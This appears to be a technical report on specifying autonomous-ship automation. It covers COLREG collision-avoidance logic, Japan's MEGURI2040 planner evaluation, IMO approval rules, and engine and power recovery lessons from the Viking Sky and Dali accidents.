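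In the port approach, navigation automation needs little range but very frequent updates. A turn that would be routine at sea may put the ship on the side of the dredged channel, so slowing down may be the only option, and a slow ship steers poorly in a crosswind. Japan Hamworthy's *次世代内航のための遠隔監視・遠隔操船システムの研究開発* (2025), a report on remote monitoring for coastal ships, describes a special rudder that can brake the ship while the propeller keeps turning forward. The project combined this rudder with a real-time map of collision risk and ran trials at sea with a cement carrier. If the risk rises sharply, the system ashore can send an alert or trigger the brake. A specification for the port approach should include the stopping distance at each speed, which hardly matters for a planner that works only in the open sea.

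CPA is less useful in the strait. It assumes that both ships hold their course, but ferries turn at the same places every day and ships in a traffic lane follow its bends. A planner that extrapolates in straight lines will raise false alarms and miss some real risks. The requirements for the strait must therefore also specify how well the software predicts turns.

### Why COLREG is hard to code

Parts of COLREG can be translated into software fairly directly. Bruhn and colleagues require their system to determine whether its ship must give way or "stand on" (hold its course and speed), and which rules apply in the prevailing visibility. The system can determine most of this from bearings, headings and a visibility reading.

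Other parts of COLREG rely on a trained reader's judgment. Rule 8 calls for action in ample time, with due regard to good seamanship, and for a change of course large enough to be readily apparent to the other ship. Under Rule 2, obeying the other rules does not excuse neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen. COLREG gives no figures for these because the right values depend on the situation. In the worked encounter, six turns of five degrees could produce much the same passing distance as one turn of 30 degrees, but the officer on the other ship might not notice any of them. A specifier who sets a minimum turn of, say, 20 degrees must also write an exception for channels where a turn that large would put the ship aground.

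Standing on is harder still, because the ship has two thresholds for manoeuvring and both require a judgement about what the other ship will do. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action, and must do so once the other can no longer avoid a collision by its own action alone.

中村 (2025), president of the Japan Captains' Association, argued in *国交省 自動運航船 安全基準・検査WG 委員からの提案*, a proposal to a government working group, that autonomous ships should act before a risk of collision arises wherever possible, and should manoeuvre so as not to alarm the ships they meet. The duty to stand on begins only when there is a risk of collision, so early action would avoid many of the dilemmas that duty creates. It would also mean more turns, many of them for ships that would have passed safely anyway, and a busy strait may not have room for them.

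COLREG also relies on ships being able to see and hear each other's signals. One short blast on the whistle means "I am altering my course to starboard", and five or more express doubt about the other ship's intentions. Lights and shapes show whether a vessel is fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre, which can reverse who has to give way. Officers also settle some encounters by radio. Bruhn and colleagues list the duty to receive and evaluate radio messages as "must/shall", while most other entries in their list use only one of the two words.

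The ships now in service mostly leave the recognition of signals to people. *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) of the four ships in the MEGURI2040 programme, shows that radar and AIS feed the automation on all four. None of the systems handles sound signals or radio, and people identify other ships' lights, shapes and light signals. On one ship, a ferry, people also do the work of the cameras. The comparison was made before the newest ship was finished, so details may have changed. This division of work still matters for a specification, because software that cannot recognise a trawler's lights may compute the closest point of approach (CPA) correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

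In encounters with several ships, COLREG's steering rules can conflict because they mostly describe two vessels at a time. If the *Alder* has to give way to a ship on its starboard bow while standing on for one to port, it cannot both turn for the first and hold its course for the second. IMO's requirement not to create a new intolerable risk applies here but does not specify which action to take.

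### How Japan tests a planner

Japan lets experienced navigators decide what counts as good seamanship. MLIT's method for checking the avoidance function, *衝突・座礁回避の機能確認手法*, starts with 80 basic scenarios meant to cover every kind of encounter. The closest distance must not fall below a set value, and former masters or people with similar experience assess the tracks. More complex scenarios follow, some modelled on real waters. If the planner does badly in some of these, the applicant may have to narrow its design domain.

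國分, in *衝突・座礁回避機能（プランナー）の評価手法*, a presentation from the ship-technology association JSTRA on how the MEGURI2040 planners fared, describes the procedure. A fast simulator runs each planner through the scenarios and calculates 13 indicators. Veteran navigators watch the results as animations. If a case is unclear, they replay it in a bridge simulator, where they can also see the manoeuvre from the other ship. A planner fails if it breaks the law or manoeuvres in an unacceptably dangerous way. The examples of failure are more specific than anything in IMO's chapter:

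- trying to pass between two ships that are closing on each other
- avoiding one ship in a way that leaves less room to avoid the next
- turning back towards the original course after avoiding one ship, and so into the path of another
- crossing close behind a fishing boat that may be towing a net

A specifier could adopt all four with almost no changes. A minimum distance alone is not enough, because in each of them the closest point of approach (CPA) to the nearest ship may look acceptable at the moment of the turn.

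Eight planners for the four ships had passed by March 2026. This is encouraging, but the simulator gives the planner complete and correct sensor data, so the test measures how well the software decides, not how well the ship detects. The judging is also not fully repeatable. Developers complained that experts gave different opinions on the same result, and wanted them to understand how coastal customs differ from those of ocean shipping. The committee's chairman wanted each basic scenario run in three versions: before the encounter develops, after it has developed, and when the other ship's unexpected behaviour has left little room to manoeuvre.

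國分 expects that machines trained on the experts' past judgments will eventually take over the judging, starting with encounters between two ships. That would make the results consistent, but it would also preserve the current experts' disagreements in the data unless someone resolves them first.

### Route execution and monitoring

Once the master has approved a voyage plan, the route-execution software compares the ship's position, heading and speed with the plan, allows for wind and current, and sends orders to the rudder and engine. Under IMO's chapter, the system should keep the ship within its deviation limits, monitor progress continuously, and alert the master if conditions require the ship to deviate from the plan.

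A usable criterion for the *Alder* in a dredged channel might require the ship to stay within 20 metres of the planned line 95 per cent of the time and never be more than 40 metres away, in crosswinds of up to 25 knots. The specification should also state which part of the ship the limit applies to. In a crosswind a ship travels slightly sideways, and at a drift angle of five degrees the *Alder*'s 140-metre hull sweeps a path about 12 metres wider than usual. The stern could therefore be much nearer the bank even when the position antenna is exactly on the line.

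### What the MEGURI2040 ships have shown

The four MEGURI2040 ships are useful evidence because they carry passengers and cargo on regular routes. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the programme, described them in an August update. *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決* (2026), a short note on the project from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the ferry's ports.

| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route |
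|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger and car ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho, in the Seto Inland Sea |
| *Genbu* | New container ship, 5,689 | Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Vehicle and cargo ship, 11,413 | Hitachi to Kushiro, with fog and many fishing boats |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya |

The ministry says the ferry steers automatically in one of Japan's most congested sea areas and berths automatically at Tonosho, a narrow and difficult port. Science Japan reported that, at a demonstration in December 2025, the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route by itself.

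The foundation describes all this as equivalent to "Level 4" in cars, meaning that the ship can complete a voyage in designated waters without human intervention. The comparison is loose. According to the DFFAS+ Consortium, one of the groups in the programme, a car reaches Level 4 through its system alone, whereas a ship does so through the system together with the way people operate it. The consortium's ships switch between five states according to the sea area and conditions, ranging from no human involvement in steering to manual steering by the crew. In an intermediate state, a person checks the system from time to time and approves its actions. The ferry's operator told Science Japan that it would make full use of the automation once the crew was more familiar with it.

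Neither the Nippon Foundation's August update nor its *Autonomous Seas* (2026), an article on the *Genbu*'s entry into service, states how much of the time these ships navigate themselves or how many times people intervened. The update also does not explain any interventions. The figures that people still quote come from a 2022 trial in which the container ship *Suzaku* sailed between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay and back. The Nippon Foundation's *Targeting 2025 for Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2022) puts the share of autonomous operation at 97.4 per cent outbound and 99.7 per cent on the return. The crew switched to manual control at times, but the account does not give the reasons. It mentions temporary gaps in the data link to shore but does not connect them to the manual periods.

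The share of time under manual steering is not very informative in any case. On a 20-hour passage, 2.6 per cent is about half an hour, which would be a minor inconvenience in empty water but, if spent getting clear of a ferry, would suggest that the software cannot yet handle the strait. A better measure would be interventions per 100 hours in each scenario, with a cause recorded for each: lost track, unclear rule, planner found no solution, or officer uneasy. Operators could collect this data from ships now in service, and flag states could ask for it during IMO's experience-building phase.

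The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports only the conclusion that planners can satisfy expert navigators in simulation and that ships equipped with them can trade in busy waters with a crew on board. No one has published how often the sensors on these four ships miss a small boat or how often the crew has to step in.

### Does an avoiding turn change the voyage plan?

One clause of IMO's chapter forbids the system to use "any modification of the voyage plan" without the master's approval. The *Suzaku* trial also shows why it matters whether an avoiding turn counts as a modification. If it does, the *Alder*'s software has to wake the master before it can turn to avoid the ship on its starboard bow.

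Approving each avoidance manoeuvre would be a considerable burden. MarineLink reported 107 of them on the *Suzaku*'s outbound voyage, in a trial with 40 hours of navigation. Even if that voyage had taken all 40 hours, the ship would have made one every 22 minutes on average. The foundation reports 107 vessels and objects avoided, which might mean fewer turns, but still far too many for one person to approve around the clock.

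The rest of the chapter suggests a different reading. Under route execution, IMO allows deviation within predefined limits, and when conditions require a deviation from the plan, it asks for an alert to the master, not an approval. The collision-avoidance requirements call for timely action without requiring the system to wait for anyone. These provisions would have little purpose if every turn were a modification. A turn is better interpreted as a deviation if it leaves the approved plan in place and the ship then returns to its track, while a new set of waypoints for the rest of the voyage is a modification.

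IMO's wording is confusing because the limits of deviation apply to the "planned route", while the alert concerns the "voyage plan". According to minutes from MLIT, members of a Japanese working group noticed the same mismatch in their national draft and asked for a single term. Industry vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), a white paper from the Japanese classification society ClassNK, lists "route planning" for collision avoidance among the functions of a navigation system. Planning software may well carry out an avoiding turn by inserting temporary waypoints, and a surveyor reading its log could take each one for an unapproved change.

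A turn that formally counts as a deviation can also, in effect, change the plan. If the *Alder* makes its 30-degree turn immediately and holds the new course until the other ship is at its closest, it will be about two miles off its track. Several successive turns like this could take it to the wrong side of a shoal, where the approved route no longer makes sense.

The specifier can deal with most of this by putting the room for avoidance into the plan itself, so that the master approves it in advance. For the *Alder* the plan might include:

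- **Open sea:** the software may go up to three miles either side of the track to avoid a collision, and must be back on it within an hour.
- **Busy strait:** it may go up to 0.3 miles to either side, without leaving the traffic lane.
- **Port approach:** it may slow the ship but not leave the channel.

Someone has to check the depth and hazards across the full width of these corridors before the master approves them. A turn within an approved corridor follows the plan and needs no alert, which spares the master most of those 107 interruptions. An Administration could still read the clause more strictly, so the applicant should agree on the interpretation with the Administration while the concept of operations is under review.

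If the only safe turn leads out of the corridor, the software should make the turn and alert the master at the same time, because the duty to avoid a collision does not depend on the plan. Continuing on a new route afterwards is a modification and needs the master's approval. The specification must state what the ship does while waiting for that approval, and for how long, if the master does not answer.

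## What engine and power automation must do

To turn away from a hazard, a ship needs propulsion, steering and electricity for both. Cargo ships have sailed with empty engine rooms at night for more than half a century, so engine automation has a much longer record than autonomous navigation. Regulators call such a room an unattended machinery space, and it is the oldest working arrangement that combines ship automation with human oversight.

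### How an unattended engine room works

IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) asked for measures beyond those for an attended engine room, particularly against fire and flooding. An unattended room needs detectors because no engineer is there to smell smoke or see water. Binding rules followed in amendments to chapter II-1 of SOLAS, which Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, lists as in force from 1 September 1984. Their general requirement is that the ship must be as safe as one with engineers in the machinery space, in all sailing conditions including manoeuvring.

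The first required function is control from the bridge. New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* follow the SOLAS wording in requiring that the officer have full control of the propeller's speed, direction of thrust and pitch, with a single control device for each propeller. The automation handles everything an engineer would otherwise do in response to the lever, including preventing overload. If the remote control fails, SOLAS requires the propeller to keep its last speed and direction, where practicable, until someone takes local control. US federal regulations (eCFR) likewise specify "as is" as the safe state for propulsion speed control. They specify the same state, plus an alarm, for a failed propulsion safety trip, so a fault in the protective circuit should not itself stop the ship.

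The other functions come into play when something breaks. Suppose a cooling-water pump fails on the *Alder* at three in the morning:

1. The pressure drops, and a standby pump starts automatically.
2. An alarm sounds in the control room and in the duty engineer's cabin. The bridge gets one too if the officer needs to know.
3. If the standby pump does not restore the pressure, the system slows the engine to reduce the heat.
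4. If the fault becomes dangerous to the engine, the safety system stops it.

If a ship normally draws its electricity from one generator and that generator fails, another must start, connect to the main switchboard and supply enough power for propulsion and steering. The essential pumps then restart, one after another if starting them together would overload the generator. When several generators share the load and one fails, the system disconnects less important equipment so that the remaining generators can keep running.

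SOLAS sets several time limits for restoring power, and they apply to different things.

| What has failed | What SOLAS requires |
|---|---|
| One of the running generators | Supply for propulsion and steering maintained or "immediately restored", with no figure in seconds |
| The main electrical supply | Emergency generator connected within 45 seconds, able to run most emergency services on a cargo ship for 18 hours |
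| Power to the steering gear of a larger ship | Alternative supply within 45 seconds, lasting 30 minutes on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and upwards and 10 minutes on others |
| Everything, including propulsion | Enough emergency capacity to restore propulsion within 30 minutes of the blackout |

The last row determines the size of batteries, air tanks and generators, but a crew may take longer than the time listed there to complete the restart. US accident investigators have pointed out that no standard exists for how long recovery from a full blackout may take. The emergency generator mostly supplies lighting, radios and navigation equipment, so a ship can meet the 45-second limit and still have no thrust.

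### What chapter 24 of the MASS Code adds

Chapter 24 keeps the SOLAS machinery rules and supplements them in nine short paragraphs. IMO wrote no expected performances for this chapter and gave no figures of its own.

Machinery and electrical installations must be available, including their backup functions, and sufficient for the ship's autonomous and remotely operated functions. This applies in normal operation, in emergencies and in fallback states, the predefined conditions a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its envelope. If the *Alder*'s fallback is to hold position off the coast, its generators must be able to power the equipment that keeps it there.

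The machinery must also tolerate the loss of the data link. If the remote engineer's screen goes blank, the *Alder*'s engine should keep running on its last safe order. Every protective function should run on board. A specifier could test this by cutting the link during a pump failure and checking that the standby pump still starts.

No autonomous or remote command may start a machine while an authorised person is working on it, and the ship needs a safe way to return the machine to service afterwards. A remote engineer may not know that anyone is there, whereas in an ordinary engine room the person working on a pump can shout to the engineer at the controls. The lockout should therefore act physically at the machine, and its status should be shown on the bridge and at the remote centre. A forgotten lockout on a backup machine leaves that backup unavailable, so the departure check has to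 look for any lockouts that remain.

In its fire chapter, IMO also requires that a fire in one compartment directly linked to control of the ship leave the ship under control or in a fallback state. A fire in any other single compartment should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback. This is a reason to keep the two halves of the electrical system in separate spaces.

### Protecting the engine or the ship

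Automatically shutting down propulsion can save the engine but deprives the ship of thrust, so SOLAS allows it only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. The Government of Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* repeats that limit and requires any override of the shutdown to be hard to operate by accident and to show visibly when it is active.

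IMO's *Resolution MSC.57(67)* (1996) amended the regulation on machinery controls for ships built on or after 1 July 1998. On those ships, the navigating officer must be warned of an imminent slowdown or shutdown in time to assess the situation. The officer must also have an opportunity to intervene, unless intervention would wreck the machinery within a short time, as with overspeed. The automatic warning serves the same purpose as a watch engineer's telephone call to the bridge before cutting power.

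The regulation does not say how long "in time" is. The answer depends on three durations:

- **H**, the time until the ship hits something if it has no thrust
- **R**, the time needed to restore thrust after a protective stop
- **D**, the time the engine can run with the fault before it fails

If R is much shorter than H, the engine should stop, because the ship loses only time. If R is longer than H, the engine should keep running at reduced power for as long as D allows, because a ruined engine costs less than a wrecked ship. When D is only a few seconds, the engine has to stop, because keeping it running gains almost nothing and may cause a fire or an explosion. The ship's safety then depends on having another source of thrust or on having stayed far enough from danger.

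### *Viking Sky*: when stopping the engines was right

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019, with 1,374 people on board. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) published its investigation as *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). The ship was diesel-electric, so its generators powered both the propeller motors and everything else. It had four diesel generators in two separate engine rooms. One generator was out of service with a broken turbocharger when the ship left Tromsø.

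Each diesel drew its lubricating oil from a tank beneath it. As the ship rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipe and the pump drew in air. The safety system stopped an engine once the oil pressure had been critically low for four seconds, a delay meant to prevent shutdowns from brief fluctuations. The manufacturer told NSIA that even if the pipe was exposed to air only briefly, the pressure could stay down for longer than that.

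| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:37 | Low oil pressure on generator 4; the system moves load to generators 1 and 2 |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down |
| 13:56 | Engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship blacks out |
| 14:12 | Engineers begin pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 is running and connected to the main switchboard |
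| 14:31 | The port propulsion motor is connected |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors are working, with the ship about its own length from grounding |

The stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling, made matters worse by retracting automatically when the speed fell below six knots after the first two shutdowns. The ship then rolled more, which could have exposed the suction pipes again. A designer who reviewed the stabilisers and the engines separately could have missed this problem.

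Overriding the shutdowns would probably not have saved the ship, because an engine that draws in air instead of oil may quickly suffer severe damage, so D, in the terms above, was short. The fault was too little oil in every tank, which defeated the redundancy. The fire and watertight boundaries between the two engine rooms gave no protection against low oil in both.

NSIA traced the low oil to several causes, including tanks that the shipyard had not designed for the rolling and pitching that SOLAS prescribes, 22.5 degrees of roll with 7.5 degrees of pitch. At the first shutdown the ship was rolling only about 10 degrees and pitching about 1 degree. In a simulation of that motion with the tanks filled to the manufacturer's highest recommended level, the suction pipe stayed under about 20 centimetres of oil. The yard disputes that the tanks broke the rule, arguing that a cruise ship of this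 size would never meet the prescribed angles. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* also attributes the blackout to insufficient oil, although the authority does not endorse all of the NSIA report's conclusions and recommendations.

Nobody had given the crew a correct filling level for the oil. The remote gauges were unreliable, partly because their sensors had a range of 15 metres and the oil was only about half a metre deep. Engineers gradually stopped trusting the low-level alarms and lowered the levels that triggered them. On the morning of the accident, the engineer on watch acknowledged four such alarms without adding oil. Automation that depends on a reserve of oil, fuel or starting air therefore needs a measurement that the crew trusts and a limit that only an authorised person can change.

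The emergency generator started within four seconds and was supplying its switchboard 16 seconds later, well inside the SOLAS limit. The automatic blackout recovery relied on starting a standby generator, but none was available because one generator was broken and the other three had been running. The crew had never drilled for this situation. To restart a diesel, they had to restore the oil pressure and reset the alarm both at the engine and in the control room, in the right order. Several attempts failed because they did not follow this procedure. About 1,000 alarms in the first ten seconds made the diagnosis harder.

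The ship drifted towards the shore at about four knots, or 2.6 nautical miles in 39 minutes. Drifting another ship's length, 228 metres, would have taken less than two minutes more, so H and R were almost equal. The anchors did not hold. Under the class societies' rules, anchors are meant for sheltered waters, not for stopping a drifting ship off an exposed coast. IMO requires autonomous ships to be able to anchor remotely or autonomously in fallback states, but the specifier should not count on the anchor to hold in a storm.

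*Viking Sky*'s managers later prepared risk assessments that limit sailing with one large generator unavailable to winds of up to Beaufort force 6. This limit is usable because it combines equipment and weather. A rule requiring three working generators but setting no wind limit would have allowed the ship to sail.

### *Dali*: recovery that depended on settings

The container ship *Dali* struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024, and six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a loose signal wire caused the first blackout (*Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, 2025). The wire's label had kept it from going fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut the supply from the high-voltage system to the low-voltage one. The ship was then about 3,200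 feet (3.3 ship lengths) from the bridge, moving at 8.9 knots, and about four minutes from hitting it.

The generators were still running. The main engine still had lubricating oil because its oil pumps used the high-voltage supply, but its cooling-water pumps used the low-voltage supply. Eight seconds after the blackout began, the safety system detected the loss of water pressure and stopped the engine, which never restarted.

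The officers on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of its alarm. NTSB considered this unrealistic on a dark ship with many alarms sounding at once. The builder said the button was for false alarms and sensor errors, so it was not designed for the situation in which it was most needed. The shutdown was originally included because the ship's first owner had chosen a classification society whose rules required it. A later owner chose another society, whose rules no longer required the shutdown, and the builder made it cancellable but did not remove it. The engine's designer had neither specified nor encouraged the shutdown.

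NTSB found that without the shutdown, the engine would have kept running at about slow ahead until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout occurred. The propeller would have kept pushing water over the rudder, which the crew needed to steer effectively. D was therefore long enough to be useful, and stopping the engine was the wrong choice for a ship in a channel.

Three other arrangements weakened the recovery.

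| Equipment | Intended recovery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer breakers | In Automatic, the second transformer takes over in about 10 seconds | The breakers were in Manual, and the crew restored power in 58 seconds |
| Fuel supply to the running generators | The normal pumps restart automatically | The crew was using a flushing pump that did not restart, and a second blackout followed |
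| Emergency generator | Connects within 45 seconds | It connected after 70 seconds, probably because an air damper did not register as open |

The NTSB judged the crew's response to the first blackout timely. In near darkness, the crew worked out that only the low-voltage side had lost power, and an electrician closed the breakers by hand. But the company had left the choice between Manual and Automatic modes to the crew. Automatic mode would have restored the steering pumps 48 seconds sooner, though it would not have prevented either blackout.

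The flushing pump shows how a reasonable workaround can remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. The pump was meant to flush fuel out of pipes during maintenance, but the crew had used it to feed two generators for at least seven months. They believed that the normal pumps and pipes held fuel that broke emission rules in some areas and might contain bacterial growth, and cleaning them would have taken several days. The flushing pump worked well in daily use, but it had no backup and its restart controls were two decks below the control room. About two minutes after the first blackout, the fuel pressure became too low for the generators to hold their speed. The power management system started a third generator but disconnected the two failing ones before the third was ready to connect, which caused a second blackout.

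Starting a replacement and disconnecting a failing generator are both sensible, but the system did them in an order that left no power supply. A specification should separately require the system to keep a weak generator connected until another takes the load, unless the weak one presents an immediate danger. Testers can check this by slowly closing a generator's fuel valve, but not by simply tripping the generator.

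The company ashore could see the *Dali*'s machinery data in real time. Its experts spoke to the crew at least daily, and its managers inspected each ship twice a year for a week or longer. They still did not know how the flushing pump was being used, and the NTSB found the same practice on at least one other ship. A remote engineer who sees normal fuel pressure has no reason to ask which pump is producing it. The monitoring therefore has to show whether each backup is ready, as well as whether the current supply is adequate. Before every port approach, the software could compare the setting of each valve, pump and selector switch with an approved list.

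If the engine had kept running, the breakers had been in Automatic and the normal fuel pumps had been in use, the pilots would have had a slow ship they could steer for most of the four minutes. NTSB did not conclude that correcting any one of these settings would have saved the bridge.

### Requirements for three scenarios

Chapter 24 sets requirements for availability and resilience "according to the mode of operation", so they may change during a voyage. The figures below are invented for the single-engined *Alder*.

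| | Open sea | Storm near shore | Port approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to danger | 20 nautical miles | 3 nautical miles downwind | 300 metres, to the bank at a bend |
| Speed towards it without thrust | 2 knots | 4 knots | 6 knots |
| Time available (H) | 10 hours | 45 minutes | 97 seconds |
| Longest time to restore thrust (R) | 2 hours | 20 minutes | No interruption from a single electrical fault |
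| Loss of cooling water | Slow down, then stop | Slow down; stop only if the bridge agrees | Slow down and keep running |
| Loss of lubricating oil, or overspeed | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Generators | One running, one on standby | Two running, one on standby | Two running, on separate switchboards |
| Engineer | On call | In the control room | In the control room |

In the open sea, the automation can give the engine priority. The *Alder* still needs lights, radar and radio within 45 seconds, because a drifting ship must be able to detect other vessels and signal that it cannot manoeuvre.

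Near a lee shore, the shore towards which the wind is blowing, the restart time determines how close the ship may go. The required distance is at least:

drift speed × restart time × safety factor

With *Viking Sky*'s drift speed and recovery time and a safety factor of two, this gives 5.2 nautical miles. The restart time should be measured in drills with no standby generator, since the automatic sequence may not work without one. The system also has to allow for false trips. In the storm, *Viking Sky*'s propellers came out of the water and raced, and the chief engineer controlled the motors by hand while an electrician stood ready to reset the overspeed trips.

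A damaged engine can also be used to move the ship farther from shore before it fails. In the *Alder*'s engine-fault scenario, if the overheating engine can run for ten more minutes at five knots, the officer can take the ship 0.8 nautical miles farther out to sea. At a drift of two knots, that gives the crew 25 more minutes for repairs. The system should therefore report roughly how long the engine is likely to last, along with the alarm.

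In the port approach, the 45-second limit is far too long. At six knots the *Alder* covers 139 metres in that time, about its own length. Power for steering and for the engine's pumps must continue without interruption if any one generator, transformer or switchboard fails. If the engine loses its oil, nothing else on the *Alder* can turn the propeller, so the ship needs an auxiliary motor on the shaft or a tug already attached. The NTSB recommended that the US Coast Guard study how large cargo ships with one engine could keep propulsion and steering in restricted waters. The Coast Guard has had rules since 1988 to ensure that automation and reduced manning do not compromise safety, but the *Dali*'s case concerns how one failure can affect an otherwise well-automated ship.

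Having a different setting for each phase creates the risk that someone can leave the wrong one selected. The navigation system already detects when the ship is nearing a channel. It could request the port settings automatically and keep the ship outside the channel until it has confirmed that each piece of equipment has accepted them.

### What stops a ship from sailing for weeks without an engineer

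An unattended engine room still depends on an engineer nearby. Standby pumps and automatic fuel transfer, slowdown and power management are standard, but people do routine maintenance, reset controllers after a shutdown, line up valves, and deal with fires and floods after they are detected. An uncrewed ship needs equipment to do each of these jobs or a design that makes the job unnecessary.

For example, SOLAS requires two service tanks for each type of fuel, each holding enough for at least eight hours at full power. On a three-week crossing, the ship would have to fill an eight-hour tank 63 times. Transferring the fuel is easy to automate, but heavy fuel also needs heating, settling and cleaning in centrifuges, which produce sludge and clog. The *Dali*'s crew chose a workaround because cleaning a fuel system takes days. A cleaner fuel would remove much of this work but would cost more.

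Leaks are harder to handle automatically, since almost every pipe joint can develop one. A sensor can detect water in the bilge and a valve can isolate the pipe, but neither can repair the joint. Isolating the pipe may also take the machine it serves out of use. Oil spraying onto a hot surface can start a fire before any tank level changes noticeably.

Maintenance could wait for port if the ship carried enough spare machinery. Suppose that a generator needs attention on average once in 2,000 running hours, an invented figure, and that failures are random and independent. Over three weeks, or 504 hours, the chance that it stops is:

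1 − e^(−504/2000) = 0.22

With nobody to repair them, the chance of losing two out of two generators is about 5 per cent, and of losing three out of three about 1 per cent. These figures are valid only if the generators fail independently, but *Viking Sky* lost three within a quarter of an hour because all of them had too little oil. Adding generators of the same kind, with the same fuel and tank design, may therefore improve safety much less than calculated. Even a single fault can divert an uncrewed ship, as happened to the *Mayflower*.

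Some developers use the term "artificial chief engineer" for software that would take over the engineer's decisions. It would monitor the machinery's condition, choose which generators to run, and reconfigure the plant after a fault. Engineers working on machinery control for uncrewed ships start from the existing unattended engine room, which still leaves many jobs to people.

The two accidents suggest that such software would do well at fixed sequences of actions. On *Viking Sky*, it could have pumped oil at the first low-level alarm and carried out the resets in the right order. On the *Dali*, automatic breakers would have acted 48 seconds sooner than a competent crew. But judging that a gauge is wrong, or that a pump with normal pressure is the wrong pump, takes knowledge of the plant that may not appear in its data. Engineers on *Viking Sky* could check the gauge with a measuring tape,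 although even then they judged a low level to be normal. An uncrewed ship would need a second, independent sensor in each tank and a minimum level calculated before it sailed.

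## Dividing each task between people and machines

The *Dali*'s company let the crew decide whether the breakers would work automatically or by hand. A specification should settle this before the ship sails for every task that either a person or a machine could do.

### Functions, tasks and agents

In the MASS Code, a function is a task, or a group of tasks, duties and responsibilities, that the ship needs in order to operate. A task is a set of actions that enables a function. IMO uses each term to define the other and sets no size for either, so avoiding collisions could be a function in itself or one task within navigation. Large functions are hard to allocate because people and software usually share them. A workable rule is to keep dividing a function until each part has one performer and one deadline.

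An agent is a person or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. Here, "responsible" must mean that the designer has assigned the work to that agent, because the master remains accountable for the ship whatever the software does.

### Performing and supervising

The Code uses "perform" and "supervise" without defining them. In practice, an agent performs an action if the action would not happen without the agent. An agent supervises an action if it would happen anyway and the agent is watching, ready to correct it.

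When software proposes an action for an officer to approve, it is hard to say which of them makes the decision. Suppose the *Alder*'s software proposes a turn. If it waits for the officer's consent, the officer makes the decision. If it turns the ship after 30 seconds unless the officer objects, the software makes the decision and the officer supervises. The screen and button could look the same in both designs. But if someone calls the officer away, the ship holds its course towards the danger under the first design, and under the second it turns whether or not the turn is sensible.

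Supervising is also work. The supervisor must find out what the performer is doing, judge whether it is right, decide whether to step in, and step in if necessary. Each step needs information, time and controls. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes two kinds of remote supervisor. A "backup" operator evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a "passive-control" operator stands by until the system asks for help. Because a passive-control operator catches only the problems that the software recognises, "supervised from ashore" is too vague for a specification.

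### The four parts of a control action

IMO's four kinds of control action (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) match the four stages of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, published in 1978, had ten levels, from fully manual to fully computer-controlled. With four stages, a designer can specify that the analysis is fully automated and a person makes the decision, which a single level on the older scale cannot express.

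Under the Code, any one of the four parts counts as a control action, so a radar that tracks ships by itself could, like the autopilot, be called "autonomous" even if an officer makes every decision. A specification avoids this by naming the parts that the software performs.

Here is one way to divide collision avoidance on the *Alder* in two of its scenarios.

| Part | Work | Open sea, clear night | Busy strait, fog |
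|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect and track other ships; notice lights, sound signals and radio calls | Software tracks ships; remote navigator identifies lights on camera and answers the radio | Software tracks ships; officer and lookout listen for fog signals and radio calls |
| Analysing | Calculate how close the ships will pass; determine which rule applies | Software | Software calculates; officer determines the rule |
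| Deciding | Choose a turn or a change of speed | Software | Officer |
| Acting | Move the rudder and check that the ship responds | Software | Helmsman, on the officer's order |
| Supervising | Watch all of this and correct it | Remote navigator | Master |

On the open sea, the remote navigator performs part of the task as well as supervising it, because this software cannot recognise a trawler's lights. The phrase "autonomous, supervised from ashore" would hide that role. If the data link fails, the ship loses both its supervisor and an input to its decisions, so the deck officer on call has to come to the bridge even though the navigation software is working perfectly.

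Errors also pass from one part to the next. An officer who relies on the software's list of ships will miss whatever the software missed. To catch a small boat that is not on the list, the officer needs a source that the software has not filtered, such as the raw radar picture or the view from the window. A navigator ashore should likewise be able to call up the unprocessed camera and radar images.

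### A generator failure is two tasks

If the *Alder*'s only running generator fails at night, the ship needs power within seconds, but finding out why the generator failed may take hours. Restoring power and diagnosing the failure should therefore go to different agents.

| Part | Restoring power | Finding and fixing the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software reads voltage, frequency and breaker positions | Software supplies the alarm log; duty engineer looks, listens and smells |
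| Analysing | Software distinguishes a dead generator from a short circuit on the switchboard | Duty engineer, with advice from the remote engineer |
| Deciding | Software chooses which generator to connect and which pumps to restart first | Duty engineer |
| Acting | Software starts the generator, closes the breaker and restarts the pumps | Duty engineer |
| Supervising | Separate monitoring unit on board | Remote engineer |

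The analysis matters even when seconds count. Connecting a healthy generator to a short-circuited switchboard would probably trip that generator as well.

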